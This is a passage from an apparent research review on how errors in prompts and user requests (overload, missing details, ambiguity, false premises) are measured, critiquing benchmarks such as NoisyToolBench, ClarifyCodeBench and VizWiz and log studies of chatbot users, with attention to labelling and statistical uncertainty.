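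*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules in a prompt from 10 to 160, along with their format and position. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of how the rules were presented. This can happen even when a model follows each rule reliably. If it follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%, of its answers. A fall in the success rate for each individual rule is better evidence of overload, and Yang and colleagues found such a fall.

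Kutomanov's own experiment tries to measure that fall using rules that are equally simple and independent of one another. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. These figures apply to one small model from 2024, and even that model had no fixed number of instructions that was "too many".

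Tian and colleagues include the "overloaded prompt" in their scheme, with the example of asking a model to translate code from Java to Python, make it faster and summarise it. Few people would now expect a leading model to struggle with that. Overload is a real type of error, but like the "relatively ill-formed" requests of 1980, a prompt is overloaded only relative to a particular system.

### One-off requests and reusable prompts

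How much these errors matter depends on how often the prompt will be used. Yang and colleagues point out that a person chatting with a model usually needs only one satisfactory answer and can keep trying until they get it. A developer's prompt has to work for many people and situations. Suppose a model correctly guesses a missing requirement 95% of the time. Ana's dinner booking then has a one in 20 chance of being wrong, and she can read the reply and correct it. A booking service with the same gap in its prompt that handles 10,000 requests a month will make about 500 bad bookings a month, for customers who have never seen the prompt.

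Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected about 57,600 distinct prompts from public software on GitHub. They call these prompts "transactional", meaning a program runs them repeatedly with different inputs, unlike "interactive" prompts in a conversation. They used a language model to divide each prompt into instructions and label what each one does, then checked samples by hand. About 90% of the labels for kinds of instruction were correct.

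On average, a prompt contained nearly seven instructions, and only 18.2% of all instructions stated the main task. The rest provided material or specified how to do the task. About 31% of prompts included a prohibition, such as not making answers too long. Many of these prohibitions are probably corrections, since developers tend to add an instruction after seeing an output they dislike. A chat user can make the same correction in the next message, so it may never appear in the first prompt.

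The collection also gives some idea of how common overload might be. Prompts contained 2.28 constraints on average, and 27.4% had none. Nearly 14% had five or more, and the largest had 155. Most therefore had far fewer constraints than the numbers at which serious trouble appeared in the tests above. But Basmov and colleagues excluded non-public company software and did not set out to cover prompts for agents, which can be much longer. They also did not judge whether the prompts' contents were right, so the data can't show how many prompts are faulty.

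With reusable prompts, it is also less clear whose intention counts. In a chat, the person who writes the request is usually the one who needs the result. Software involves at least two people, and a prompt can do what one of them wants but fail the other. The travel service's developer may be happy with a prompt that never mentions visas, but a customer who is turned away at the border will not be.

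### Old categories or new ones?

The old categories seem worth keeping because people still mistype, leave things out, hold false beliefs and ask for the impossible. The main changes are in how systems respond to these errors and how people discover them, and neither requires new names for the errors. Keeping the old terms also lets researchers compare errors in prompts with errors in database queries from 1980.

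Tian and colleagues argue for a new scheme because a prompt now functions as source code, which a developer has to test, update and maintain. This argument is convincing for prompts in software, because a classification of single requests has no category for a prompt that fails after a model update or only with certain inputs. The argument is weaker for one-off chat requests, where the older types plus overload seem to cover most of what these studies describe. None of the studies tested this directly by asking independent annotators to sort prompts into the older types and reporting how many did not fit.

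A more basic objection, drawn from Subramonyam and colleagues' work, is that every older category compares a request with an intention, and a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not have formed an intention yet. One answer is to judge the request by whether they reject the result. But Subramonyam and colleagues also warn that people become attached to the first version they see. Someone who would have chosen a funny toast if they had thought about it first may be satisfied with a solemn one, and the same request would then count as complete.

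## How do annotator-written queries get their error labels?

An obvious source of instruction errors is a *user log*, a record of requests that people made for their own purposes. Companies rarely release their logs because the requests contain private information and have commercial value, as de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning explain in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020). Many researchers therefore ask people to write requests for a study, and then classify the faulty ones. These *annotator-written queries* are easy to collect because the writers do not need the result. But the writers may not have wanted anything, which makes the queries hard to label, since several types of error are mismatches between a request and what its writer wanted.

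### Ten volunteers and 100 APIs

NoisyToolBench is a benchmark of faulty requests to language models that use tools. To find out what goes wrong in such requests, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Learning to Ask*) chose 100 APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another) on subjects from sports to finance. Ten volunteers with a bachelor's degree, good English and experience of using language models each wrote one instruction per API, for a total of 1,000 queries. Wang and colleagues then picked out the faulty queries by hand and sorted them into four categories.

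| Category | Example | Type of instruction error | Share of faulty queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | Underspecified | 56.0% |
| Multiple references | Asking who directed "The Matrix" | Ambiguous | 11.3% |
| Errors | Logging in to Twitter with the wrong details | Incorrect | 17.3% |
| Beyond tool capabilities | No example given | Out-of-capability | 15.3% |

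Wang and colleagues based their classification on queries that people had written, whereas most of the classifications of faulty prompts described earlier came from theory or from research on other kinds of text. Their classification has no category for contradictory requests, and they do not say whether they found any.

"Missing key information" is the easiest label to check, because an API normally lists the details it requires. But the label still depends on context, since "How is the weather today?", another of their examples, would be complete on a phone that shares its location.

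The "multiple references" example is less convincing. Wang and colleagues explain that there are several versions of "The Matrix", possibly with different directors, but most people would assume the question is about the 1999 film. They also describe this category as similar to missing information but subtler. The total for the two categories is more trustworthy than either share, because a second annotator might well have divided the queries between them differently, which would change both shares but leave the total at 67.3%.

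The "errors" category is the most doubtful. In the example, the user gives the account name "abcde@gmail.com" and the password "123456", and Wang and colleagues explain that the user might have mistyped them. Any password might be mistyped, and nobody can tell from the text whether this one was. Only the account's owner or a login attempt could show that the details are wrong. If a volunteer wrote this query, the account probably didn't exist, since few people would give away a real password in a study. The volunteer would have typed the made-up password as intended, with no real account for it to match.

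The 17.3% may therefore include placeholders that few real users would type. It probably also leaves out plausible wrong values, such as a flight date off by a day, because an annotator could not notice them.

### Are these "real-world" instructions?

The volunteers who wrote the 1,000 queries were not using the tools for anything, although Wang and colleagues call the queries "real-world user instructions" and criticise an earlier study for not systematically examining how real users behave. Someone who has a train to catch will seldom ask for an alarm without giving a time, but a volunteer who has reached the sixtieth API can complete the task by writing "Set an alarm to wake me up".

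The setting could also have made omissions rarer. If the volunteers saw the documentation for each API, they had a list of required details that ordinary users never see. So the 56.0% could be too high or too low as an estimate for real users, and the study doesn't show which.

The direction of the bias is easier to guess for requests beyond the tools' capabilities, which are probably underrepresented. The volunteers were shown a particular API and had to write something that would call it. Real users often don't know which tools an assistant has, so they are more likely to ask for something it cannot do. The smart-home study by Oulasvirta and colleagues had a similar limitation.

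The design also weights every API equally, with ten queries each. People presumably ask about the weather much more often than they use most of the other 99 APIs. If some APIs need more details than others, the share of missing information in real use would depend on which APIs are popular.

### Who checked the labels?

In describing their analysis, Wang and colleagues say only that they identified and categorised the faulty queries manually. They don't report the number of faulty queries or any measure of inter-annotator agreement on the labels.

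Near the end of the paper, Wang and colleagues credit the four categories to ten annotators and a two-round cross-check, which suggests a more careful procedure. But they describe a cross-check in detail only for the benchmark's test items, which they made separately by editing 200 fault-free instructions from an existing dataset. Different people annotated and verified each test item, and they redid any disputed item until they reached a consensus. An earlier version of the paper, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), also describes the cross-check only for the test items. It is therefore unclear whether anyone checked the labels behind the four percentages.

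Asking the writers would have been a better check than asking a second annotator, and it was feasible. Five of the volunteers came back later to rate the clarifying questions a model had asked about their own instructions (the average was 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and helpfulness). They could also have said whether they had forgotten to include the time for the alarm, assumed the system would know it, or never had a time in mind.

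The test items probably do not follow the reported shares. Wang and colleagues say the dataset reflects the distribution they found, but they give no counts by category. Every accuracy score they report for a single category is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 items per category, and four categories of 50 would make up the 200 items. If the categories are that size, missing information accounts for 25% of the test items instead of 56%.

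### How precise are the shares?

The four percentages narrow down the number of faulty queries, because each is a whole number of queries divided by that total. The smallest total that fits all four is 150, split into 84, 17, 26 and 23 queries. This is only an inference, since 248, 300 and many larger totals also fit, so the error rate is unknown. It would be 15% if 150 queries were faulty and 30% if 300 were.

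Suppose the total was 150. Another ten volunteers would have written different queries, and a 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much the shares could vary for that reason. (The method produces a range that contains the true share in about 95% of repeated samples.) For missing information, the usual approximation is:

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 150) = 0.56 ± 0.08

The interval therefore runs from about 48% to 64%. But the formula treats the 150 queries as independent, and they came from only ten people. A volunteer who writes short, general instructions will probably leave out details again and again. The standard correction multiplies the variance by a *design effect*:

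1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of faulty queries per writer and ρ is the correlation between two queries by the same writer. With 15 queries per writer and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4. The 150 queries then give about as much information as 62 independent ones, which widens the interval to 44–68%.

| Category | Share | 95% interval, independent queries | 95% interval, queries clustered by writer |
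|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% | 48–64% | 44–68% |
| Multiple references | 11.3% | 6–16% | 3–19% |
| Errors | 17.3% | 11–23% | 8–27% |
| Beyond tool capabilities | 15.3% | 10–21% | 6–24% |

Missing information is the most common category under any of these assumptions. The order of the other three is uncertain because a difference between 26 queries and 17 could easily be due to chance, even if all the queries were independent.

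Collecting more faulty queries from the same ten writers would not help much. With 300 of them, 30 from each writer, the design effect rises to 3.9 and the interval for missing information is still 45–67%. The study would have needed more writers to narrow it substantially. The queries may also cluster by API, because an API that requires five details gives every writer more chances to forget one.

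The intervals do not account for wrong labels, which could matter as much. If 10 of the 26 "errors" were harmless placeholders, the total would fall to 140 and the share of missing information would rise to 60%, even though no query about alarms or the weather had changed. The intervals also do not show how far the volunteers differ from real users, because they only describe what similar volunteers would write if given the same task.

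### Deleting details from complete requests

Other researchers avoid much of the labelling problem by starting with a complete request and removing a detail. Whoever removes it knows what is missing and can label the error accordingly. The deleted text also provides the correct answer if a model asks about the missing detail.

For *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write queries for combinations of tools from the same subject area. Human reviewers checked that the queries were coherent and the details valid, which produced 575 complete queries. The researchers then removed details that the tools required, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?". Some queries contained several such details and could be shortened in more than one way, so the researchers ended up with 599 underspecified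 queries.

They also tested whether models noticed the gaps. In 33% of the underspecified cases, GPT-4o judged that it had enough information and then passed the task. Some of the missing details may have been easy to guess, which would make the gaps "benign" in Pu and colleagues' sense. The grading could also explain the passes. GPT-4o graders decided whether each response solved the user's query, and if they saw only the shortened version, a report on any city would answer "What is the weather?". Either way, removing a required detail does not guarantee that the response will be graded a failure.

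In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure. They started with programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection with hidden tests for checking solutions. Two PhD students removed one to three pieces of information from each problem without adding or rewriting anything. For every deletion, they wrote the question a model should ask and took the answer from the deleted text. They worked independently at first, then checked each other's edits and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Of the resulting 419 tasks, 199 have one deletion, 169 have two and 51 have three.

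The students had to confirm that each shortened problem sounded natural, that a reader could not reliably recover the missing information from the rest of the problem, and that the answer restored the original meaning. Two of the paper's three worked examples appear to fail the second condition, which is the important one.

In one example, a program has to process up to 100 instructions that either add a card to a stack or remove the top one. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. The rest of the problem still implies this, because the stack starts with 100 cards and 100 instructions cannot empty it before the last removal. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the first sentence of the problem.

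In the other example, the problem asks for the shortest palindrome (a string that reads the same in both directions) beginning with a given string. The students removed a sample showing that ABC should produce ABCBA. A model then wrote a program that would turn ABC into ABCCBA, which is too long. The sample would have helped, but the problem still included the word "shortest". Fang and colleagues attribute both failures to ambiguity, but both look more like careless reading by the model. The third example is sound because it removes a rule about the edge of a map that a reader might not guess.

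Two examples are weak evidence about the other 417 tasks, but they show that two careful people can agree on a label that the text does not support. Fang and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed on labels before their discussions. The Cohen's kappa of 0.89 in their paper measures agreement between a model and people on whether a question asked during testing corresponded to one of the prepared questions.

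They also sorted the gaps into ten types, including missing units and unstated rules for breaking ties. Undefined terms and unclear output formats were the most common. Their frequency reflects what programming-contest problems contain and what two students chose to delete. Contest problems specify an exact output format because a program marks the answers, but a person asking for help with a spreadsheet would have no reason to be so exact.

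A more general weakness is that editors and users leave things out for different reasons. The editors deliberately removed details that mattered, while users omit details that seem obvious, that they have forgotten or that have not occurred to them. For instance, the developers' prompts that Yang and colleagues examined often lacked conditional requirements, which an editor could delete only if someone had written them first. Deletion is a good way to test whether a model detects a known gap, but it doesn't show which gaps are common.

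### Having a model write the errors

A language model can write faulty requests in much larger numbers. For *ClarEval*, GPT-4o rewrote each of 750 programming problems three times, once removing the goal, once removing technical conditions, and once replacing a precise term with a vague one. This produced 2,250 faulty requests, a third of each type. The proportions result from the design, as in *AM-Bench* and Mis-prompt.

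Three senior software engineers reviewed the requests. They checked whether each was impossible to solve without assumptions, whether it resembled what a user would write, and whether the prepared replies for later questions matched the original problem. About 12% of the requests needed to be removed or rewritten. The engineers' agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.82. This figure seems to measure agreement on which requests to keep. The instruction given to GPT-4o had already determined each request's type of error.

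*ClarEval* also includes a small test of realism, which most such benchmarks lack. Two experts rated the naturalness of 50 generated requests and of real questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, the generated requests averaged 4.12 and the real ones 4.25. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that there is none. If the experts rated 50 of each and the published spreads are standard deviations, the two are fairly close, since the real questions could be up to about 0.4 points more natural, or the generated ones up to about 0.15.

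The test is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4o can imitate how programmers word vague questions. It does not show that programmers omit the goal as often as they omit a technical condition, because a request can sound natural even if hardly anyone sends it. Stack Overflow is also an imperfect comparison, since people there write for strangers who may scold them for a poor question, and they may take less care with a chatbot.

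### Questions by people who can see the answer

Question-answering researchers met the same problem before anyone was writing faulty prompts for language models. Two of their best-known datasets, both based on Wikipedia, got their questions from very different sources. For SQuAD, released in 2016, paid workers read a passage and wrote questions about it with the answers in front of them. Natural Questions, released in 2019, takes its questions from anonymised Google search logs, where the people typing them presumably wanted to know something.

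*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) argues that people write different questions depending on whether they have seen the answer. People who don't know the answer write more underspecified questions. For example, someone who asks "What is sugar made from?" may want a chemical formula or the names of some plants, while a person who had just read a passage about sugar beet would probably have asked something narrower. People who can see the answer also tend to reuse its words.

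Clark and colleagues measured the second effect using questions they collected in 11 languages. They showed annotators the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked what they would like to know that the text did not tell them. The questions could be on almost any subject, so "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Clark and colleagues then counted the words each question shared with the text around its answer, ignoring the 100 most common words. In English, the average was 0.38 words for their dataset. It was 1.52 for XQuAD, which consists of SQuAD questions and their translations, and 0.91 for MLQA, another dataset built in the style of SQuAD.

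They give no comparable count for underspecified questions, so the only support for the first effect is examples and a plausible argument. The effect still suggests caution about volunteers who write queries with an API in view, because they may borrow the API's terms and mention its required details more often than someone who only has a problem to solve.

The share of unanswerable questions also depends on the method. Natural Questions and TyDi QA both contain many, because people ask things without knowing whether a given article has the answer. In TyDi QA, the article that Google ranked first did not answer between 46% and 82% of the questions, depending on the language. SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD, also has many unanswerable questions, but its designers chose the number, since annotators wrote them on purpose, as *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) points out.

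De Vries and colleagues found similar effects in other datasets. They call research *ecologically valid* if its results carry over to naturally occurring situations, and they list five common ways datasets fall short: artificial language, artificial tasks, writers who are not potential users, scripts that influence the wording, and interfaces that allow only one question at a time.

Their example of unsuitable writers is similar to NoisyToolBench. For Spider, a dataset of questions to databases, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, with instructions to cover certain patterns in SQL, the language for querying databases. None of the students needed anything from the databases. One question asks for the names of customers "who bought product "food" at least once", which reads like SQL translated into English. Wang and colleagues' volunteers also had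 to cover a list of technical functions, and they may also have described the function where a user would describe a need.

Scripts have an even more direct effect. In MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about travel bookings, one script told the writer to look for a restaurant that "should serve chinese food and should be in the south". The writer asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think that most people would say "Chinese restaurant". That shorter request could be underspecified under the definitions used for Ana's request, because it leaves out the area. The script prevented this error by telling the writer which area to ask for.

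Requests written one at a time also miss omissions that rely on earlier conversation. De Vries and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which 36% of the questions people asked a database depended on something earlier in the conversation, as "Speed?" did in Carbonell and Hayes's example. NoisyToolBench's volunteers wrote separate instructions for separate APIs, so they had little reason to write such questions.

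### Pictures that the writer cannot see

Questions about images offer the clearest comparison between invented and real needs. For VQA, a large dataset from 2015, paid workers looked at a picture and tried to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could answer easily. One aim of the research was to help people with impaired vision, but the workers who wrote the questions could see.

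*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used questions from blind people, who had taken a picture with a phone app, recorded a spoken question about it and waited for an answer. More than 11,000 people had asked 72,205 questions in four years, and users agreed to share about two thirds of these anonymously. The final dataset contains just over 31,000 questions.

Gurari and colleagues found that 28.63% of the questions were unanswerable, meaning that at least half of ten workers said so. Often the picture was too blurred or did not show what the person was asking about. VQA's instructions almost rule out such questions. VizWiz also contains faults that an annotator would be unlikely to invent. In "oven set to thanks?", for example, the recording started too late and included the user's "thanks" at the end. A reader can still guess that the user wanted to know the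 oven's temperature.

Artificial errors were a poor substitute for real ones. Other researchers had trained a detector for irrelevant questions on questions they had paired with the wrong pictures. When Gurari and colleagues used it to find unanswerable questions in VizWiz, its average precision (a score out of 100 for how well it ranks the unanswerable ones first) was 30.6. A random ranking would score about the same, since nearly 29% of the questions are unanswerable. Their best detector trained on VizWiz scored 71.7. The artificial errors fit the same general label as the real ones, "question does not fit picture", but had different causes.

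Datasets of real requests also lose some errors before publication. Gurari and colleagues removed 14,796 of the 48,169 shared questions, mostly to protect privacy or because the recording contained fewer than two words. The short recordings alone accounted for 7,477 questions, more than 15% of those shared. Removing them was reasonable because they contained no question to answer, but they may have been the most incomplete requests in the collection. The published dataset therefore probably understates how often users of the app failed to ask a usable question.

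Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) provide some contrary evidence in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* They labelled about 30,000 questions from VizWiz and 15,000 from VQA by why people had answered them differently, using nine reasons that included ambiguity, difficulty, poor images and synonymous answers. Five workers looked at each question with its ten answers, and a reason counted if at least two workers chose it. Most reasons were about equally common in both datasets, despite their different origins, and ambiguity was the most common in both.

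The two large differences match what the writers were doing. Difficult questions made up about 12% of the VQA sample, whose writers were trying to stump a robot, and about 3% of the VizWiz sample. Poor images affected 2.6% of the VQA questions and 23.8% of the VizWiz questions. On this evidence, a writing task changes the errors it directly encourages or prevents and may have little effect on others.

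The similarity in ambiguity between the datasets is harder to interpret. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute 81.3% of the disagreements at least partly to ambiguity, but the workers saw the conflicting answers before they judged the question, and they had to choose at least one reason. Questions labelled "ambiguous" usually also had labels for synonyms or for answers at different levels of detail. If one person answers "plane" and another "Boeing", the question may have been clear, but a worker who sees both answers could easily also tick "ambiguous". Some of the agreement between the datasets may therefore come from the labelling task they shared.

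The results also depend on which questions are included. *VQA Therapy* (2023) applied the same labels to a different selection of questions from the two sources and found differences of more than 10% for four of the labeled reasons, including ambiguity.

Questions can be useful even if their writers are not real users. Clark and colleagues' annotators were also taking part in a study, but their instructions gave them some freedom to be curious. Researchers studying instruction errors could similarly let volunteers bring their own tasks, have them write down what they want before they write the request, and ask them afterwards about anything that seems to be missing. This would be slower than handing out 100 APIs. As a compromise on the cost of realistic data in general, De Vries and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount for testing and continuing to train systems on artificial data.

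## What errors do real users make?

User logs come from people with real goals, so they avoid the main weakness of annotator-written queries, but they seldom record what those goals were. Researchers have worked around this by comparing users' first attempts with their last, judging the wording alone, or asking users what went wrong. The resulting percentages range from under 5% to almost 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

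### First and last attempts

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search many sources over many steps and write a long report with citations. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When a report did not match their expectations, they revised the question and asked again until they were satisfied. The agent could not hold a conversation, so each revision had to restate the whole question, which makes the versions easy to compare.

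The study collected 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them (87%), the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled what was new in each final question, then discussed their differences and merged similar labels by consensus into three categories. The examples below come from published test questions that the team later shortened, not from the three researchers.

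| Missing from the first question | Share of the 176 pairs | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | Time, place, population or field | Dropping "during the COVID-19 pandemic" |
| Terminology | 37% | Technical terms and named things | Writing "a fungus" for *Duddingtonia flagrans* |
| Preferences | 33% | Criteria, comparisons or format of the answer | Dropping a request to compare strengths and weaknesses |

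The three categories cover 94% of the 176 pairs, and 21% of the pairs lacked more than one type of information. Their shares add up to 115%, which is consistent with nearly all of that 21% lacking exactly two types. Missing scope would account for 39% of labels if the percentages were calculated from labels instead of pairs.

The two coders looked for added information, so they could find almost nothing except omissions. If someone typed the wrong year and then corrected it, the coders might have put the correction under "scope" or among the 27 pairs they set aside. The study therefore can't show how common incorrect or contradictory questions were.

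It is also unclear whether every detail added in the final question counts as an omission from the first. A researcher who has never heard of *Duddingtonia flagrans* cannot type its name, but may learn it from the agent's first report and use it in the next question. Reading a report can also change what someone wants to know. Subramonyam and colleagues' point about unfinished intentions applies here, since the final question may express a plan the person did not have when writing the first.

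Participants shared a chat only if the first answer had disappointed them, so the 87% leaves out questions that worked straight away and is not an error rate. The 176 would be 59% of all questions if the three researchers asked 300 altogether, and 18% if they asked 1,000.

Three people is also a very small sample. With about 59 pairs each, and the same correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier for NoisyToolBench's writers, the 176 pairs provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. The 95% interval for missing scope is then roughly 26% to 64%, so the three categories could easily rank differently in another group.

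### What the omissions cost

To measure the effect on answers, Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same types of information from questions in three benchmarks for deep research. They first tested whether its rewrites resembled real first attempts. They had it produce 486 shortened versions of the researchers' 176 final questions, then showed GPT-4o each version beside the question the person had originally typed. GPT-4o picked out the machine-written one 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

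This is mildly encouraging, but GPT-4o is an old model and may be bad at the task, and no people took the test. As with the generated requests in *ClarEval*, a question can sound human and still lack a detail that a person would have included.

Three agents then answered the complete and the shortened benchmark questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer against the complete question. Removing scope or obscuring terminology usually lowered the scores noticeably, while removing preferences often made no significant difference. Making all three changes at once lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

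One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsils was removed, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the benchmarks, citations supported the agents' claims about as well as they did with the complete questions, so a user would get a properly sourced report on a somewhat different subject. The agents rarely asked clarifying questions, doing so in at most about 18% of runs for any combination of agent, benchmark and type of omission.

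The largest losses probably overstate what happens to real users. To produce the most heavily shortened versions, GPT-5.4 mini was told to remove "all the important details", but only about a fifth of the real first questions lacked more than one type of information. The effect of a single omission is closer to the typical case, and even then an omission does not always lower the score. In a question about biogas, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when "sodium hydroxide" was replaced with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent".

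### Three quarters of short questions

Underspecification appears much more common in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot logs also used to check RUT-Bench's categories. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026), GPT-4o labeled 500 WildChat questions and marked more than 75% of them as underspecified.

The labelling prompt defined a question as underspecified if it "lacks the detail required to give a concrete answer". The other label was for questions clear enough to answer without guessing the user's intent. This definition works well for Kirsten and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out how often questions have several valid answers. For example, they count "Why do people lie?" as underspecified because the answer could be psychological, social or philosophical.

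That question is underspecified, by the definition used for Ana's request, only if the person asking would reject one of those answers. Many people would accept any of them, so 75% is too high an estimate of instruction errors in this respect. The estimate also misses some errors, because GPT-4o would have no reason to suspect that a detail like the wheelchair was missing.

The choice of questions also matters. Kirsten and colleagues kept only English questions to GPT-4 models, each 15 to 100 characters long and ending in a question mark. Ana's full request to the booking assistant would meet the length limit at 92 characters, but the filter would exclude it because it is an instruction. The filter also removes any prompt with a pasted document or a paragraph of background. The remaining requests have the least room for detail, so it would be surprising if most of them were fully specified.

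The study behind RUT-Bench had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 conversations from the same collection, with instructions to leave doubtful cases unlabelled. The model found at least one of six kinds of faulty behaviour in only 22.6% of them. Estimates from one log can thus differ more than threefold because of how researchers select the requests and how they instruct the labelling model.

### Questions with a false premise

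Estimates for false presuppositions are older and rest more on human judgement. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected questions posted between 2011 and 2019 on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About 26% of the 8,466 labelled questions contained a false presupposition. One person asked how power plants store current (they don't), and another asked why people in saunas don't get burned if water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam.

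Two annotators read each question and the forum's most upvoted reply, then decided whether the reply exposed a false assumption. A third settled disagreements. Relying on the reply saved the annotators from researching thousands of scientific questions and gave some assurance that other readers had understood the question the same way. It also meant that a false belief counted only if that reply addressed it.

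People found the task hard without that reply. Two workers who could search the web but not see the reply scored 71 out of 100 against the official labels, compared with 85 for workers who could see it. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the errors made without the reply. They attributed 43% to real disagreement about what the question meant or assumed, or about whether the false belief was important enough to correct, and another 23% to websites contradicting each other.

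The total also depends on the definition. Yu and colleagues counted questions whose assumptions were only partly wrong. Another team that used the same forum excluded these and found 10%. Yu and colleagues put the share below 5% in Natural Questions, the dataset of Google searches, and attribute the low figure to heavy filtering by the dataset's makers.

They also sorted 50 of the false presuppositions by type. Only 6% assumed that something existed when it didn't, the kind of error Kaplan's program could detect by looking for empty sets. Most of the others concerned what things are like, what they do or what causes them.

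The newer estimate for chatbots is lower. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 WildChat questions by hand and found false presuppositions in about 13%. The sample is small, but the 95% interval of about 8% to 21% still excludes the forum's 26%. One likely reason for the gap is that people go to an explanation forum to ask about things that puzzle them, and false beliefs often cause that puzzlement.

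The estimate was meant to show that benchmarks made up entirely of false premises are unrealistic. It is good enough for that, but too imprecise to distinguish 10% from 15%. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen expect higher rates of false premises in fields such as medicine and law, where the public knows less.

### What users say went wrong

One advantage of asking users is that they know what they wanted. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice models, sorted 621 cases of user dissatisfaction into 25 categories. A case could fall into several categories. In 13.2% of cases, users complained that the model had misunderstood their intent. They complained more often that it had failed to carry out the task (23.7%) or had talked for too long (17.2%). In 56.7% of cases, they mentioned at least one of three problems with conversational quality, including long answers and unnatural intonation.

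These are complaints about replies, and faulty requests could have caused many of them or few. "It misunderstood me" might follow an ambiguous question or a clear one. If someone wanted a short answer but didn't say so, a complaint about length would count in this study as the model's fault. If that person had asked again and added "in two sentences", the coders in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* would have recorded a missing preference, which is the user's omission.

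Other collections of complaints have the same slant. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research on what dissatisfies users, including misunderstood intent, the wrong tone, needless refusals, vague content, false statements and contradictions. All of these describe what the system did, except misunderstood intent, which could be the fault of either the user or the system. Most people would describe a bad experience this way, and it may often be fair, but it makes complaints a poor source for estimating what share of requests were faulty.

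Even direct ratings of each answer are easy to misread. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses 107 English conversations in which people marked the ChatGPT responses that had dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages came immediately after such a response. But the collection includes only conversations in which people had something to mark, so the rate across all conversations could be much lower.

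### Errors that leave no trace

Users complain about a problem or rephrase their request only if they notice the problem and think responding is worth the trouble. Participants in *Feedback by Design* often did not think it was. Several said that under time pressure they accepted an imperfect answer and fixed it themselves. "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting", one explained. Inexperienced users commonly gave up, and some did not know they could tell the system what was wrong. The log of such a conversation may look the same as one where the first answer was perfect.

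Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how often users don't remark on failures. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 English WildChat conversations and marked 63% as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

That 79% is partly due to the 63% of all conversations that contain only one user message, which leaves no later message in which the user could object. In longer conversations the figure was 50%, which is probably fairer. Even at that rate, a researcher who relies on complaints and corrections would miss about half of the failures.

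The labels should be treated with some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well on whether and how a conversation had failed (kappa 0.84) when they read only a short report of signals, such as the user expressing frustration, but kappa fell to 0.62 when they read the conversation itself. Two readers of the same summary will agree more easily, even if the summary is wrong. The most common label was "the walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation, but satisfied users also leave without explanation.

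Potts and Sudhof count bad outcomes from any cause, so their figures are not rates of instruction error. One of their common types, "the silent mismatch", describes what an unnoticed omission would produce. The model's answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither the user nor the model mentions the mismatch. This type is hard to label because the labeller has to infer the user's goal from the same words that the model misread.

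Users are especially unlikely to notice their own false beliefs, because they lack the knowledge that would reveal the error. The model could supply that knowledge, but often doesn't. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote queries with false presuppositions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, left 26 to 42% of the false presuppositions unchallenged.

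If users notice some errors more readily than others, counting second attempts will also misstate how common each error is. Suppose 100 requests omit the desired length and 100 omit the population of interest, and the agent guesses wrongly every time. A ten-page answer is hard to overlook when the user wanted a paragraph, so perhaps 90 of the first group try again. A user who cares about children might not notice that a report relies on studies of adults, so perhaps only 45 of the second group try again. The log then contains twice as many second attempts for missing lengths as for missing populations, although the two omissions were equally common.

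### Why the figures cannot be compared

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these results or compare them with NoisyToolBench's finding that 56.0% of faulty queries lacked key information.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts | Who judged |
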